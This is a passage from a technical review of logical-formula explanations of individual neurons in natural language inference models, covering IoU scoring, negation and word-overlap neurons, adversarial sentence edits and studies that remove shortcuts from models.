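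Part of the gain from longer formulas could also be luck. Suppose a neuron were on at random for 10% of the pairs. For a word that occurs in 20 hypotheses, the neuron would be on for about two of those pairs on average. But among 500 such words, there would be five or six for which it was on at least six times, and adding one of them to the formula with OR would usually raise the score. This gain would vanish on new pairs. Each such word adds less than 0.01, so luck probably matters little for formulas of five concepts and considerably more for formulas of thirty.

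Several controls could separate these explanations:

- Fit the formula on half of the pairs and score it on the other half. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate data for finding and evaluating explanations, whereas Mu and Andreas use the same pairs for both.
- Shuffle the neuron's on and off values among the pairs and repeat the search. This keeps the firing rate and destroys any connection with the sentences, so whatever score remains comes from the search.
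- Run the search on an untrained copy of the network. Its neurons still respond to words, so this reveals how much of the fit comes from the design of the network and the data rather than from training.
- Compare the winning formula with the best plain list of words of the same length, joined only by OR. A clear advantage on new pairs would be evidence that AND and NOT do useful work.

Two studies of probes, described in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), show why such controls matter. Zhang and Bowman found that probes could read linguistic properties from untrained networks with high accuracy, unless the probes had very little training data. Hewitt and Liang assigned random part-of-speech tags to words, and probes learned these as accurately as the real tags unless the probes were extremely small. Mu and Andreas don't report comparable controls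 for their NLI formulas.

Mu and Andreas report that longer formulas differ more from neuron to neuron. When formulas are limited to one concept, 39% of the labels in the NLI model are each given to only one neuron. This rises to 86% with up to three concepts and 100% with up to ten. They interpret this as specialisation, but with so many possible formulas, even two neurons that respond to nearly the same sentence pairs would rarely get exactly the same one.

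### What a formula leaves out

A formula doesn't capture how strongly the neuron responds. The clustered method of La Rosa and colleagues partly fixes this for image models by fitting a separate formula to each range of activation, but its scores still have the firing-rate problem. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, applied the method to an image classifier and found that average IoU fell steadily from 0.219 in the weakest of five ranges to 0.070 in the strongest. Yet La Rosa and colleagues had found mostly generic formulas in the weakest range. The most likely reason is that weak activations are more common, so broad formulas match them easily. La Rosa and colleagues recommend reading IoU alongside other measures, such as whether the neuron's activation stays the same when everything in the image is hidden except the part that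 matches the formula.

Formulas are also limited to the concepts on the list. If a neuron responds to something else, the search returns listed concepts that correlate with it. For example, the formula for neuron 302 is true if the hypothesis contains "for", "to", "home", "after" or "their". The neuron might respond to these words, or to phrases about purposes and destinations. It might also respond to long hypotheses, which are more likely to contain at least one of the five words. Sentence length isn't on the list, so the search can't return it. Mu and Andreas warn that a concept's absence from the formulas doesn't prove that the model fails to encode it.

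For images, the 2025 paper by La Rosa and Gilpin removes the fixed list of concepts. The user types in any concepts, and a separate model marks where each one appears in the photographs. In the strongest range of activations, the resulting formulas had an average IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 for formulas based on human annotations. An equivalent for NLI could easily check for individual words, but it would need a parser or another language model to label properties such as who does what to whom, or which words "not" governs. Those labels would contain some mistakes.

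Even with a complete list, correlated concepts could replace each other, and a tiny difference in score can decide between them. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) gives two formulas for one image neuron. The formula "(Pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop" scores 0.0691 and suggests that the neuron responds to pink mountains, while "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat" scores 0.0687 and suggests that it responds to meat. The difference of 0.0004 is too small to be a good reason to believe one interpretation over the other.

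### How often the search misses the best formula

A new algorithm found the first of those formulas, and beam search found the second. Before this algorithm, nobody knew how far beam search fell short of the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that trying every formula of up to three concepts would take about 400 million hours on their larger sets of image concepts.

Their algorithm avoids most of that work by calculating limits on the scores. For each unfinished formula, it calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach, assuming that the remaining concepts add as many hits and as few false alarms as possible. It also calculates a score that the formula is certain to reach. If one formula's upper limit is below another's guaranteed score, the algorithm discards the first formula and all its extensions. The upper limit is never too low, so the algorithm never discards the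 best formula. On the most complex image data, the search took an average of 96 minutes per neuron, about the same as the original beam search.

In three image classifiers, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The optimal formulas scored only slightly higher. In the ResNet, for example, they raised the average score of the affected neurons from 0.073 to 0.077. The differences often involved AND and AND NOT, which beam search handles poorly because it can't revise its earlier choices. This is a concern for NLI, where the most interesting formulas use these operators to compare the premise with the hypothesis.

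In some cases, both methods used the same concepts and got the same score but connected them differently. One beam-search formula was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset can't test this because it has no picture of a ball pit in a dining room. The optimal formula was "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers. The same problem can arise with sentence pairs. The exception in "hyp:sleeping AND NOT pre:guitar" would be tested only if some pairs had "sleeping" in the hypothesis and "guitar" in the premise.

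Nobody has applied the clustered, open-vocabulary or optimal method to the NLI neurons in these studies. La Rosa and Gilpin expect the optimal search to be slow there. It works fastest when many locations match exactly one concept, because it can then calculate scores exactly instead of estimating limits on them. A sentence pair matches dozens of concepts, since every common word and part of speech counts as a concept. It is therefore unknown how often a better formula exists than the published NLI one, and whether it would change the interpretation of the neuron.

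## What the formulas show: negation, conjunction and premise-hypothesis comparisons

Most of the formulas found for NLI neurons amount to lists of words in the hypothesis, often combined with a test of word overlap. A few compare particular words across the premise and hypothesis, and a few contain "not" or "nobody", but no formula shows that a neuron tracks what a negation applies to. Some of the most strongly activating inputs suggest subtler comparisons, which the formulas can't express.

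The evidence covers a small part of the layer. When Mu and Andreas allowed up to three concepts per formula, 22 neurons shared nine formulas, which made up 14% of all the distinct formulas. This implies about 64 distinct formulas across about 77 of the layer's 1,024 neurons. The main text shows seven neurons that illustrate the paper's argument. The appendix lists another 25 that were not hand-picked. They are the first, in numerical order, that were on for at least 500 sentence pairs. These 25 are about a third of the total, so they are a better guide to what is typical. All the formulas below have at most five concepts.

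### Comparisons between the two sentences

Five neurons illustrate how the formulas compare premise and hypothesis. Only the differences between a neuron's three label weights affect the prediction, because adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change it.

| Neuron | Formula | IoU | Entailment weight | Neutral weight | Contradiction weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | (((pre:man AND NOT hyp:man) OR hyp:eating) AND NOT pre:woman) OR hyp:dancing | 0.123 | −0.046 | −0.021 | 0.040 |
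| 15 | NOT pre:sits AND (hyp:sits OR hyp:sitting OR hyp:eating OR hyp:sleeping) | 0.239 | −0.083 | −0.059 | 0.086 |
| 99 | (overlap above 75% AND NOT hyp:adjective AND NOT pre:people) OR pre:basket OR pre:tv | 0.118 | 0.043 | −0.029 | −0.021 |
| 0 | pre:noun AND NOT overlap above 50% AND NOT hyp:base verb AND NOT hyp:outside AND NOT hyp:near | 0.355 | −0.027 | −0.018 | 0.027 |
| 6 | (pre:noun AND NOT overlap above 25% AND NOT hyp:people AND NOT hyp:there is) OR hyp:tall | 0.239 | −0.063 | 0.022 | 0.009 |

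Mu and Andreas describe neuron 870 as gender-sensitive, and its inputs support that description better than its formula does. One pair printed in the paper has the premise "A guy pointing at a giant blackberry" and the hypothesis "A woman tearing down a giant display". The neuron's activation on this pair is 29.31, but the formula is false for it because the premise contains "guy" rather than "man". The neuron may respond to a change from male to female rather than to one missing word. It may also respond mainly to women in the hypothesis, since the hypothesis of the other printed pair is "Women are working with flowers". The clause NOT pre:woman counts somewhat against the second, simpler explanation, but two examples are too few to decide between the two.

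Neuron 15's formula is a weaker comparison than the paper's caption for it, "sitting only in hypothesis", suggests. The formula excludes premises only if they contain the exact word "sits", so it is true of the premise "A woman is sitting on a bench" and the hypothesis "A woman is sitting outside", even though both women are sitting. In one of the pairs printed for this neuron, a person is walking through an airport in the premise and sitting in a lobby in the hypothesis. The neuron's activation of 30.68 on this pair multiplies the odds of contradiction against entailment by nearly 180, compared with the neuron switched off.

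High lexical overlap activates neuron 99, and the neuron favours entailment, which is consistent with the lexical overlap heuristic. But the two sentences in its strongest printed pair, "A woman in a light blue jacket is riding a bike" and "A women in a jacket riding a bike", share only about half of their distinct words, so the formula is false here too. Apart from the misspelling, every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise. The neuron might be detecting that the hypothesis only leaves things out. This often guarantees entailment, but none of the four overlap thresholds measures it.

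Neurons 0 and 6, by contrast, lower the score for entailment when the sentences share few words. Neuron 0 favours contradiction and neuron 6 favours neutral. This heuristic is sensible but can fail. On the premise "a girl prepares herself for the swim meet" and the hypothesis "the girl has swam before", neuron 6 has an activation of 25.25 and the model predicts neutral, but the dataset's label is entailment.

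Overlap is by far the most common kind of comparison in the unselected neurons. It appears in 15 of the 25 formulas, and ten of those require it to be low. Nine of these ten neurons have a negative weight to entailment. High overlap, however, doesn't always favour entailment. The formula for neuron 257 requires a preposition in the hypothesis together with either "their" or an overlap above 75%, or else the word "friend". This neuron favours neutral, and its strongest printed pair is:

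- Premise: "a dressed up woman walking next to a store at night"
- Hypothesis: "a dressed up woman is walking next to a pharmacy at night"

Another of its pairs copies a caption and adds "sad" before "man". A third copies a long caption but changes white socks to blue ones. The neuron is strongly active for near-copies that add or change a detail, which is difficult without comparing the sentences in some way. A model that relied on overlap alone would label all three pairs as entailment.

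Comparisons of a particular word between premise and hypothesis are rarer. None of the 25 formulas tests whether the same word occurs in one sentence but not the other, as the formula for neuron 870 does with "man". Only four include a specific premise word. Three of them use "for", "blue" and "and" respectively, and the fourth uses both "sitting" and "water". Neuron 870 is therefore not typical, though it isn't unique, since Mu and Andreas report several gender-sensitive neurons in the layer.

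### A missing word is not a negated one

NOT is everywhere in these formulas, but the true-or-false values only indicate whether a word is present, as Madsen and colleagues explain. NOT hyp:sleeping, for example, doesn't mean that somebody is awake:

| Hypothesis | hyp:sleeping | NOT hyp:sleeping | hyp:not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man is sleeping | true | false | false |
| The man is not sleeping | true | false | true |
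| The man is awake | false | true | false |
| The man is sleeping, not reading | true | false | true |
| The man is reading, not sleeping | true | false | true |

"The man is awake" and "The man is not sleeping" mean much the same, but NOT hyp:sleeping is true only of the first. The last two hypotheses show why the features can't capture scope, the part of the sentence that a negation applies to. The premise "A man is sleeping on a sofa" entails the first of these and contradicts the second, but they contain the same words and the same parts of speech, so every feature has the same value for both.

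Of the 25 unselected neurons, 19 have formulas containing the logical operator NOT. Only four have formulas containing the English words "not", "no" or "nobody", and only neuron 70's formula contains both. Those four neurons are therefore the relevant ones for studying how the network handles negation, and we can't learn anything about it by counting logical operators.

### Neurons with "nobody", "no" and "not"

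| Neuron | Formula | IoU | Entailment weight | Neutral weight | Contradiction weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | hyp:nobody AND NOT pre:hair AND NOT pre:adverb AND NOT pre:'s | 0.465 | −0.117 | −0.053 | 0.047 |
| 386 | (hyp:preposition AND overlap above 75%) OR hyp:not OR hyp:no OR hyp:only | 0.198 | −0.075 | 0.014 | 0.060 |
| 362 | hyp:not OR hyp:there OR hyp:near OR hyp:outside OR hyp:outdoors | 0.188 | 0.041 | −0.027 | −0.062 |
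| 941 | hyp:inside OR hyp:not OR hyp:indoors OR hyp:moving OR hyp:something | 0.151 | 0.086 | −0.030 | −0.023 |

Neuron 39 closely matches a single word, "nobody", with an IoU of 0.465. If the neuron were on for 500 pairs, that score would require "nobody" to occur in at least 233 of the 10,000 hypotheses, but Poliak and colleagues counted the word only 52 times. The neuron was therefore probably on for far fewer than 500 pairs, despite the cut-off that Mu and Andreas describe. That would make the match more impressive, because chance could hardly produce one this close between a rare word and a rarely active neuron.

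The other clauses of its formula are less convincing. There is no obvious reason why hair in the premise should matter, and with so few pairs, a handful of coincidences could have added that clause. The formula also excludes premises that contain adverbs. Because the standard tags count "not" as an adverb, the formula is false whenever the premise contains "not", which might be expected if the neuron compared polarity. But it is also false when the premise contains adverbs such as "quickly" and "together", which are much more common than negations in photo captions.

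In neuron 386, "not" and "no" appear together with near-copies of the premise, and the neuron favours contradiction. In one printed example, the premise has a boy holding up two newspapers and the hypothesis is "a boy is not holding anything". The neuron's activation for this pair is 26.37, which multiplies the odds of contradiction against entailment by about 35. The formula for another neuron, in the appendix, joins "nobody", "not", "no" and "one" with an overlap threshold. That neuron also favours contradiction, and its printed hypotheses include "the band has no bass players" and "the boy has no clothes on".

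In all of these pairs the premise is affirmative, so contradiction is the right answer. None of the 25 formulas has a negation word for the premise, but this isn't good evidence that the network has no neurons that compare polarity. Only 38 examples in SNLI have negation in both sentences, so a neuron that detected negation in the hypothesis but not in the premise would be on for almost the same pairs as one that detected any negation in the hypothesis. The search would probably return hyp:not for either neuron, which makes SNLI a poor dataset for finding neurons that compare polarity.

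### Why "not" appears in neurons that favour opposite labels

Neurons 362 and 941 also have "not" in their formulas, but they favour entailment. If "not" activated all of these neurons equally, their effects would largely cancel. For example, neuron 386, with an activation of 30, multiplies the odds of contradiction relative to entailment by about 57. If neuron 362 has the same activation, the combined factor falls to 2.6.

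Two neurons with hyp:not in their formulas may still respond to entirely different sentences that contain "not". At an IoU of 0.188, adding "not" with OR can improve the formula for neuron 362 even if the neuron is off for about five out of six of the pairs that the clause adds. The search also considered every other word, so the clause isn't meaningless, but it doesn't establish that "not" reliably activates the neuron. None of the three printed pairs for neuron 362 contains "not". Two have hypotheses that begin "there are", and the third pairs three women kicking their feet in the water with "more than one person is touching a liquid". All three hypotheses follow from their premises and describe the scene in vaguer terms.

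The word does occur in hypotheses that follow. One printed pair for neuron 941 has the premise "Two people are sitting in a station" and the hypothesis "A couple of people are inside and not standing". Here "not standing" follows from "sitting", so a model that always treated "not" as a sign of contradiction would be wrong. There are at least three possible explanations for why "not" appears on both sides:

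- Each neuron could respond to a different group of cue words that happens to include "not". The word then has no consistent role, and the rest of the hypothesis decides the label.
- Neuron 941 could be on when a negated hypothesis follows from the premise and neuron 386 when it conflicts with it. In that case, earlier parts of the network have already worked out something about what the negation does.
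- In one or both neurons, "not" could be a weak correlate that slightly improved the score.

Comparing the neurons' activations on every hypothesis with "not", separately for each label, would help distinguish these explanations. If the second is right, the two neurons should be active on different pairs even when the other words in the hypothesis are similar. Mu and Andreas don't report this comparison. The appearance of "not" on both sides rules out the crude idea that the network has a single channel through which "not" always produces contradiction, but it doesn't show that the network can identify which part of a sentence "not" applies to.

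### Conjunctions that trim a broad concept

In principle, AND could reveal neurons that need two things to occur together, such as a man and a guitar. In practice, it mostly joins a concept that is true of nearly every pair to a list of exclusions. The formula for neuron 16, with an IoU of 0.387, is:

pre:noun AND NOT hyp:wearing AND NOT hyp:sleeping AND NOT hyp:sitting AND NOT hyp:eating

Almost every caption contains a singular noun, so the first concept rules out very few of them. The other four can be combined into one negation, because (NOT a) AND (NOT b) is the same as NOT (a OR b). The formula is therefore true, roughly, when the hypothesis contains none of the words "wearing", "sleeping", "sitting" and "eating". A neuron can compute this with a positive constant and a negative weight for each word.

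The label weights fit this simpler description. Neuron 16 has a weight of −0.042 to contradiction, so it lowers the score for contradiction by default and stops doing so when one of the four words appears. Neuron 15 does nearly the reverse, turning on for "sleeping", "sitting" and "eating" and raising the score for contradiction. Although neuron 16's formula is a string of ANDs and NOTs and neuron 15's is mainly a string of ORs, both neurons seem to carry much the same information about the same words.

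Only five of the 25 formulas use AND to require two concepts, or groups of concepts, to both be present. In four of them, one of the required concepts is a full stop in the hypothesis. The fifth, for neuron 386, requires a preposition and high overlap. No formula requires two particular content words, such as two nouns or a noun and a verb. If the layer contains neurons that are on only for specific combinations of meanings, they are either missing from this sample or beyond what the features can describe.

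Neuron 473 shows how little a formula of this kind can explain. Because its formula is true of nearly every pair, its IoU of 0.586 implies that the neuron is on for roughly 60% of pairs and off for the other 40%. The three words the formula excludes, "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody", probably account for only a few percentage points of that 40%, and what else turns the neuron off is unknown. The formula fits the neuron's weight of −0.050 to contradiction, since all three words are typical of contradictions.

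### Unique formulas and long formulas

The percentages of unique formulas that Mu and Andreas report count distinct formulas rather than neurons. Dividing them by the average number of neurons per formula gives the share of neurons with a formula to themselves:

| Maximum length | Formulas that belong to one neuron only | Average neurons per formula | Neurons with their own formula |
|---|---|---|---|
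| 1 | 39% | 3.30 | 12% |
| 3 | 86% | 1.20 | 72% |
| 5 | 96% | 1.04 | 92% |
| 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

Some of the increase comes from trivial differences between formulas. At a maximum length of three, four neurons share the formula "pre:noun AND NOT overlap above 50% AND NOT hyp:outside". Two more have the same formula with the noun in the hypothesis, and another two have it with a threshold of 75%. These count as three distinct formulas, though there is no evidence that the eight neurons have three different functions.

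The printed examples also show neurons with different formulas responding to the same inputs. Neurons 70 and 98 are both strongly active when the premise describes a man playing ice hockey and the hypothesis is "people are swimming in the lake". All three printed hypotheses for each neuron involve swimming, and the two neurons have similar label weights, yet "swimming" appears only in the formula for neuron 98. The formula for neuron 70 lists "in", "nobody", "sitting" and "cat", and it is true of the swimming examples only because they contain "in" and have low overlap. A reader could not tell from its IoU of 0.164 that the formula misses what the neuron's strongest inputs have in common.

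The rise in IoU beyond thirty concepts is also ambiguous. A neuron may add up small contributions from dozens of words, as the hypothesis-only classifiers did. Or it may respond to one simple feature that isn't on the list, which the search approximates with more and more words. Neuron 302 may be an example of the second, since all three of its printed hypotheses include a destination, but one of them, "a dog is running towards his owner", contains none of the five words in the neuron's formula. A longer formula could add "towards", then "into", and keep raising the IoU without ever including the concept of a destination.

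### Decision rules or word lists?

Mu and Andreas conclude that many of the NLI neurons correspond to simple decision rules, based mostly on words, and that individual neurons encode known shortcuts. A more modest reading is that the neurons respond to lists of cue words, and that the structure comes from the search, which has to describe them using AND, OR and NOT.

The deflationary reading seems more accurate for most of the formulas. The exclusions amount to word lists, conjunctions of content words don't appear, and most of the words tend to occur with a particular label. For example, "sleeping" and "nobody" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in the measurements by Gururangan and colleagues. A weighted sum over the hypothesis's words could produce many of these patterns without any comparison to the premise.

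The overlap neurons are harder to dismiss, because overlap depends on both sentences and word lists alone can't account for it. Neuron 257 is the best evidence that these neurons respond to more than individual words. "Pharmacy" is hardly a standard cue for neutral, and the pair is neutral only because the premise mentions a different kind of building. The examples for neurons 870 and 99 also support this. But the evidence consists of two or three strong activations per neuron, and it supports a richer comparison of sentences than the formulas describe, not the formulas themselves. In several of these cases, the formula is false on pairs that strongly activate the neuron.

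These results also come from one layer of one network trained on one corpus. Mu and Andreas leave open how neurons in other layers build up and combine concepts. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper pointed out that several neurons may encode a feature jointly. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) similarly note that methods that match neurons to concepts by co-occurrence don't find groups of neurons that work together, and don't connect the concept to the model's prediction. In this layer, the label weights partly fill the second gap because they give each neuron's direct effect on the scores, but they don't identify which property of the sentences activated the neuron.

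Nobody seems to have published a replication on a transformer trained for NLI. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate neuron descriptions, calls the method primarily applicable to convolutional neurons, the kind used in image models. Applying it to a transformer would require further choices, because each neuron has a separate activation for every token. According to Sajjad and colleagues, researchers studying properties of whole sentences commonly either combine the activations across words or use only the vector of the opening marker. These two approaches could easily produce different formulas for the same neuron.

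## Do the formulas predict errors and the effect of edited sentences?

If a formula captures a shortcut, it should help predict when the model makes errors and which changes to a sentence will cause them. Mu and Andreas tested both. The fit of a neuron's formula predicts the model's accuracy, though perhaps for reasons largely unrelated to shortcuts. They also used the formulas to produce four edited sentence pairs that the model gets wrong. Neither test involved switching off a neuron to see what changes. Later studies did this with parts of other NLI models, with mixed results.

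### Accuracy while a neuron is on

For each neuron, Mu and Andreas measured the whole model's accuracy on the sentence pairs that activate the neuron, and compared it with the IoU of the neuron's formula. In the NLI model, the correlation was −0.60 for formulas of up to three concepts (p < 10⁻⁸), so the model tends to do worse when neurons with well-fitting formulas are active. In the image classifier, it was +0.31 for formulas of up to ten concepts. IoU therefore accounts for about 36% of the variation in accuracy between NLI neurons and about 10% between image neurons (the squared correlations).

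Mu and Andreas attribute the opposite signs to the different kinds of concepts in the two tasks. The image concepts are things people labelled in photographs, such as beds and water, which help identify a scene. The NLI concepts are mostly single words, which are too simple for the reasoning the task requires. If a short rule about words describes a neuron's behavior, the neuron is probably responding to a spurious cue, and the model performs worse as a result.

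The anticorrelation weakens as the formulas get longer, which fits this account. A short formula can closely match only neurons with simple behaviour, but a long one can approximate almost any neuron, so the scores of long formulas are a poorer guide to which neurons are simple.

### Other explanations for the correlation

One difficulty with the authors' interpretation is that shortcuts usually give the right answer on SNLI, and the accuracies come from ordinary SNLI validation pairs. ESIM, for example, did much better on pairs whose label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone than on the rest. A neuron that detects a reliable cue should therefore be active mainly for pairs that the model gets right. The interpretation would work only if the well-explained neurons followed cues that often mislead.

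IoU is also a poor indicator of whether a neuron follows a shortcut. Neurons 870 and 99, which illustrate the gender and overlap heuristics, have low scores, while neuron 473, which Mu and Andreas label "unclear", has one of the highest.

How often each neuron is on could explain the correlation instead. A neuron that is on for most pairs can easily get a high IoU, and the model's accuracy on those pairs can't be far from its overall accuracy. A rarely active neuron usually has a lower IoU, but it may be on mainly for easy pairs. Suppose the model is right on 80% of all pairs. One neuron is on for 60% of them, and the model is right on 80% of those. Another is on for only 10%, mostly blatant contradictions, where the model is right 95% of the time. The first neuron would have the higher IoU and the lower accuracy, even if it followed shortcuts no more than the second did.

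This would also explain why the anticorrelation weakens as formulas get longer. When a formula has only one concept, the best label for many neurons is "the premise contains a noun", and its IoU is close to the neuron's firing rate. Longer formulas add details specific to each neuron, so their IoU depends less on the firing rate. The image result doesn't have this problem, because every image neuron is on for the same share of locations.

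The mix of labels could matter too. If the model is worse at neutral pairs, for example, then neurons that fire mostly on neutral pairs will have low accuracies whatever they detect. Mu and Andreas don't report the correlation with firing rate held constant or calculate it separately for each label, though either would be easy with the same data. Repeating the test on HANS, where the overlap shortcuts often fail, would test their explanation more directly.

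Finally, a low IoU can mean that the neuron does something sophisticated, or that it responds to something simple that isn't in the list of concepts, such as sentence length. A NeurIPS reviewer of Mu and Andreas raised a similar question. If explaining neurons reveals little about accuracy, is this because individual neurons contribute little to it, or because the method can't find explanations that relate to the model's decisions? We can't answer this from the correlation, because it doesn't measure how much a neuron contributes. A neuron with equal weights to the three labels would never affect a prediction, but it would still have an accuracy and an IoU.

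### Editing a sentence to exploit a neuron

The second test uses the formulas to design sentences that should mislead the model. The formula suggests which word will turn a neuron on, and the neuron's label weights suggest which way the prediction will then move. The trick is to add the word in a way that makes a different label correct. Mu and Andreas call the results "copy-paste" adversarial examples and print four for NLI:

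| Neuron | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen | The ladies are cooking → **Nobody but** the ladies are cooking | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
| 133 | 5 women sit around a table doing some crafts | 5 women sit around a table → 5 women sit around a table **near a couch** | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
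| 15 | A blond woman is holding 2 golf balls (the edit cuts a clause about her reaching into the hole) | A blond woman is sitting down | contradiction → neutral | contradiction → contradiction |
| 941 | Two people are sitting in a station → Two people are sitting in a **pool** | A couple of people are inside and not standing | entailment → neutral | entailment → entailment |

Neuron 39 detects "nobody" in the hypothesis and favours contradiction, so adding the word should push the prediction toward contradiction. But "nobody but the ladies" means that the ladies are cooking and no one else is. The premise doesn't say whether anyone else is cooking, so the correct label is neutral. The model predicts contradiction, as if "nobody" applied to the ladies as well. SNLI contained little evidence against this reading, since "nobody" always appeared with the contradiction label in the counts by Poliak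 and colleagues.

Neuron 133 responds to words related to couches and being indoors, with weights of −0.125 to entailment and 0.088 to contradiction. The premise doesn't mention a couch, so adding one to the hypothesis makes the correct label neutral, but the model again predicts contradiction. This cue may come from the instructions to SNLI's crowd workers, which gave pets on a couch as an example of a contradiction.

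The edits for neurons 15 and 941 are weaker evidence. They leave the cue in the hypothesis and change the premise so that the correct label changes, but the model's prediction stays the same. This would happen if the model relied on the cue, but also if it did not respond to the change in the premise for any other reason.

### What the edits add, and what they leave out

Unlike the correlation, the edits change an input and check the effect on the output. The first two also test fairly specific predictions, since the formula and weights together suggest a particular wrong answer. But four successes mean little without the number of attempts, which Mu and Andreas don't report. Another NeurIPS reviewer of their paper called the examples tantalising but complained that there were "no large-scale measurements, tables, or graphs". The paper also has no control edits, such as adding "near a window"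 instead of "near a couch".

The edits also can't isolate the neuron they target, because a new word can affect every neuron in the network. "Nobody" also appears in the formula for neuron 70, another neuron that favours contradiction. The word may turn off neuron 473, which normally lowers the score for contradiction. If neuron 473 had an activation of 30, switching it off would alone multiply the odds of contradiction against entailment by about 8. The model might therefore make the same mistake without neuron 39. Anyone who had counted how often "nobody" occurs with each label could also have thought of this edit without looking inside the network.

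Results from the image models show the same problem. Mu and Andreas found a neuron that responds to water that isn't blue and makes the label "swimming hole" more likely. Making the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto" both in this network and in several others that don't contain the neuron, so the edit seems to exploit a bias that all the networks learned from the training data.

A direct test for neuron 39 would be to set its activation to zero on the edited pair and recalculate the prediction. This would take almost no computation, since only one weighted sum separates the neuron from the label scores, but the paper doesn't report such a test. One reviewer described the edits as a test of causality. Mu and Andreas are more careful and warn against relying too heavily on the explanations "as causal proof that a model is encoding a concept".

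### Edits on a larger scale

Ravuru and Srivastava come much closer to measuring a success rate, although the logical formulas they test describe sentences rather than neurons. They had GPT-4o propose shortcuts as short pieces of code that return true or false for a sentence pair. Statistical filtering reduced 625 candidates to ten. GPT-4o then rewrote pairs to remove each shortcut while keeping the correct label. Each shortcut's code was used to check that the shortcut was gone, and a second language model judged the label without being told the intended one.

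Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered BERT's probability for contradiction by an average of 7.9 percentage points across about 420 pairs. Removing high word overlap lowered its probability for entailment by 11 to 15 points. Nine of the ten shortcuts passed the test on BERT and six on RoBERTa, so a pattern in the training data doesn't affect every model equally. The tenth shortcut had the strongest statistical association with its label but only 27 usable pairs, too few to tell whether the models rely on it.

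One of the confirmed shortcuts is an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". A single neuron can't compute an exclusive or from two yes-or-no inputs. Removing this pattern lowered BERT's probability for contradiction by 8.6 points, about as much as removing negation from the hypothesis alone. BERT may therefore just react to negation in the hypothesis, so the result is no evidence that it compares the polarity of the sentences.

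When a pair contained several shortcuts, GPT-4o tried to remove them all, so the effects are upper limits for each shortcut. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 edited NLI pairs clearly kept their label. In the example that Ravuru and Srivastava print, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" in the hypothesis with "cannot" and "unknown", which counts as removing negation only because "cannot" isn't on the list of negation words.

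### Silencing the parts that carry shortcuts

Mu and Andreas asked whether pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, would mostly remove the "lower quality" neurons. Nobody seems to have tested this on the neurons with published formulas. The closest studies turn off or adjust parts of other models, then measure accuracy on sentence pairs where shortcuts fail.

The most recent is again by Ravuru and Srivastava, who used a method called LEACE to erase the directions in the hidden state that carry the confirmed shortcuts. A direction usually involves many neurons. These are the accuracies on HANS, averaged over three training runs:

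| HANS pairs | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, where the shortcut works | above 97% | 72% | above 97% | 59% |
| Not entailment, same words | 10% | 50% | 81% | 95% |
| Not entailment, unbroken stretch of the premise | 1% | 36% | 30% | 59% |
| Not entailment, complete clause or phrase | 5% | 34% | 41% | 63% |
| All pairs | 52.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% | 71.6% |

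The large gains on the middle rows come partly from predicting entailment less often, even where it is correct. BERT also lost about 15 points on MNLI. Retraining worked better than erasing. BERT trained alongside a simple model that handled the shortcuts reached 65.0% accuracy on HANS and lost no more than 1.2 points on MNLI.

Another approach is to strengthen useful parts of a model instead of silencing harmful ones. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) selected attention heads in Gemma 3 1B that help connect a word such as "what" with its role later in the sentence, as in "what did she buy?". Multiplying these heads' activations by 1.5 raised HANS accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, still close to guessing.

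Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, silenced individual neurons in the last hidden layer of a BERT model trained on MNLI. For each label, they compared a neuron's median activation on misclassified pairs with its median on correctly classified ones. They set the neuron to zero if its median was higher on the misclassified pairs. They then retrained the output layer.

They measured success by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among six groups of pairs, which are divided by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. The groups differ greatly in size. In the training split that *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) describes, 11,158 of the hypotheses with negation have one label, and only 1,521 and 1,992 have the other two.

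Worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.1%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.1%. Retraining the output layer without silencing any neurons gave a worst-group accuracy of 63.4%, so the silencing seems to matter. The choice of data matters even more, since worst-group accuracy dropped to 42.0% when Zheng and colleagues selected the neurons using training pairs instead of validation pairs. Their method selects neurons by the model's errors and doesn't identify what those neurons respond to, so it can't show whether formulas would pick out the same neurons.

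Removing a part of a model that detects a shortcut can also make the model much worse at avoiding it. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, searched a BERT model trained on MNLI for smaller networks that behaved like the full model. The same nine attention heads appeared in every one, including those that failed almost completely on the difficult HANS pairs. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences, which a model needs to do to measure overlap.

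This BERT model correctly classified 86.7% of sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the outputs of three of the nine heads with their averages over the training data. Accuracy on the swaps fell to 3.6%, while accuracy on MNLI fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. To detect that two people have swapped roles, a model first has to detect that the same people appear in both sentences. The heads that make the shortcut possible apparently also supply the information that other heads need to override it.

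## Do neuron labels hold up, and is the single neuron the right unit?

A neuron can be labeled with a formula or with a phrase in plain English. Researchers have tested English labels more strictly than the NLI formulas, and many of the English labels failed. Several recent studies still defend single neurons as a way to understand language models, partly by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. These results come from general language models and tasks other than NLI, such as tagging words or naming state capitals, so they are only indirect evidence about the NLI neurons.

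### Testing a label in both directions

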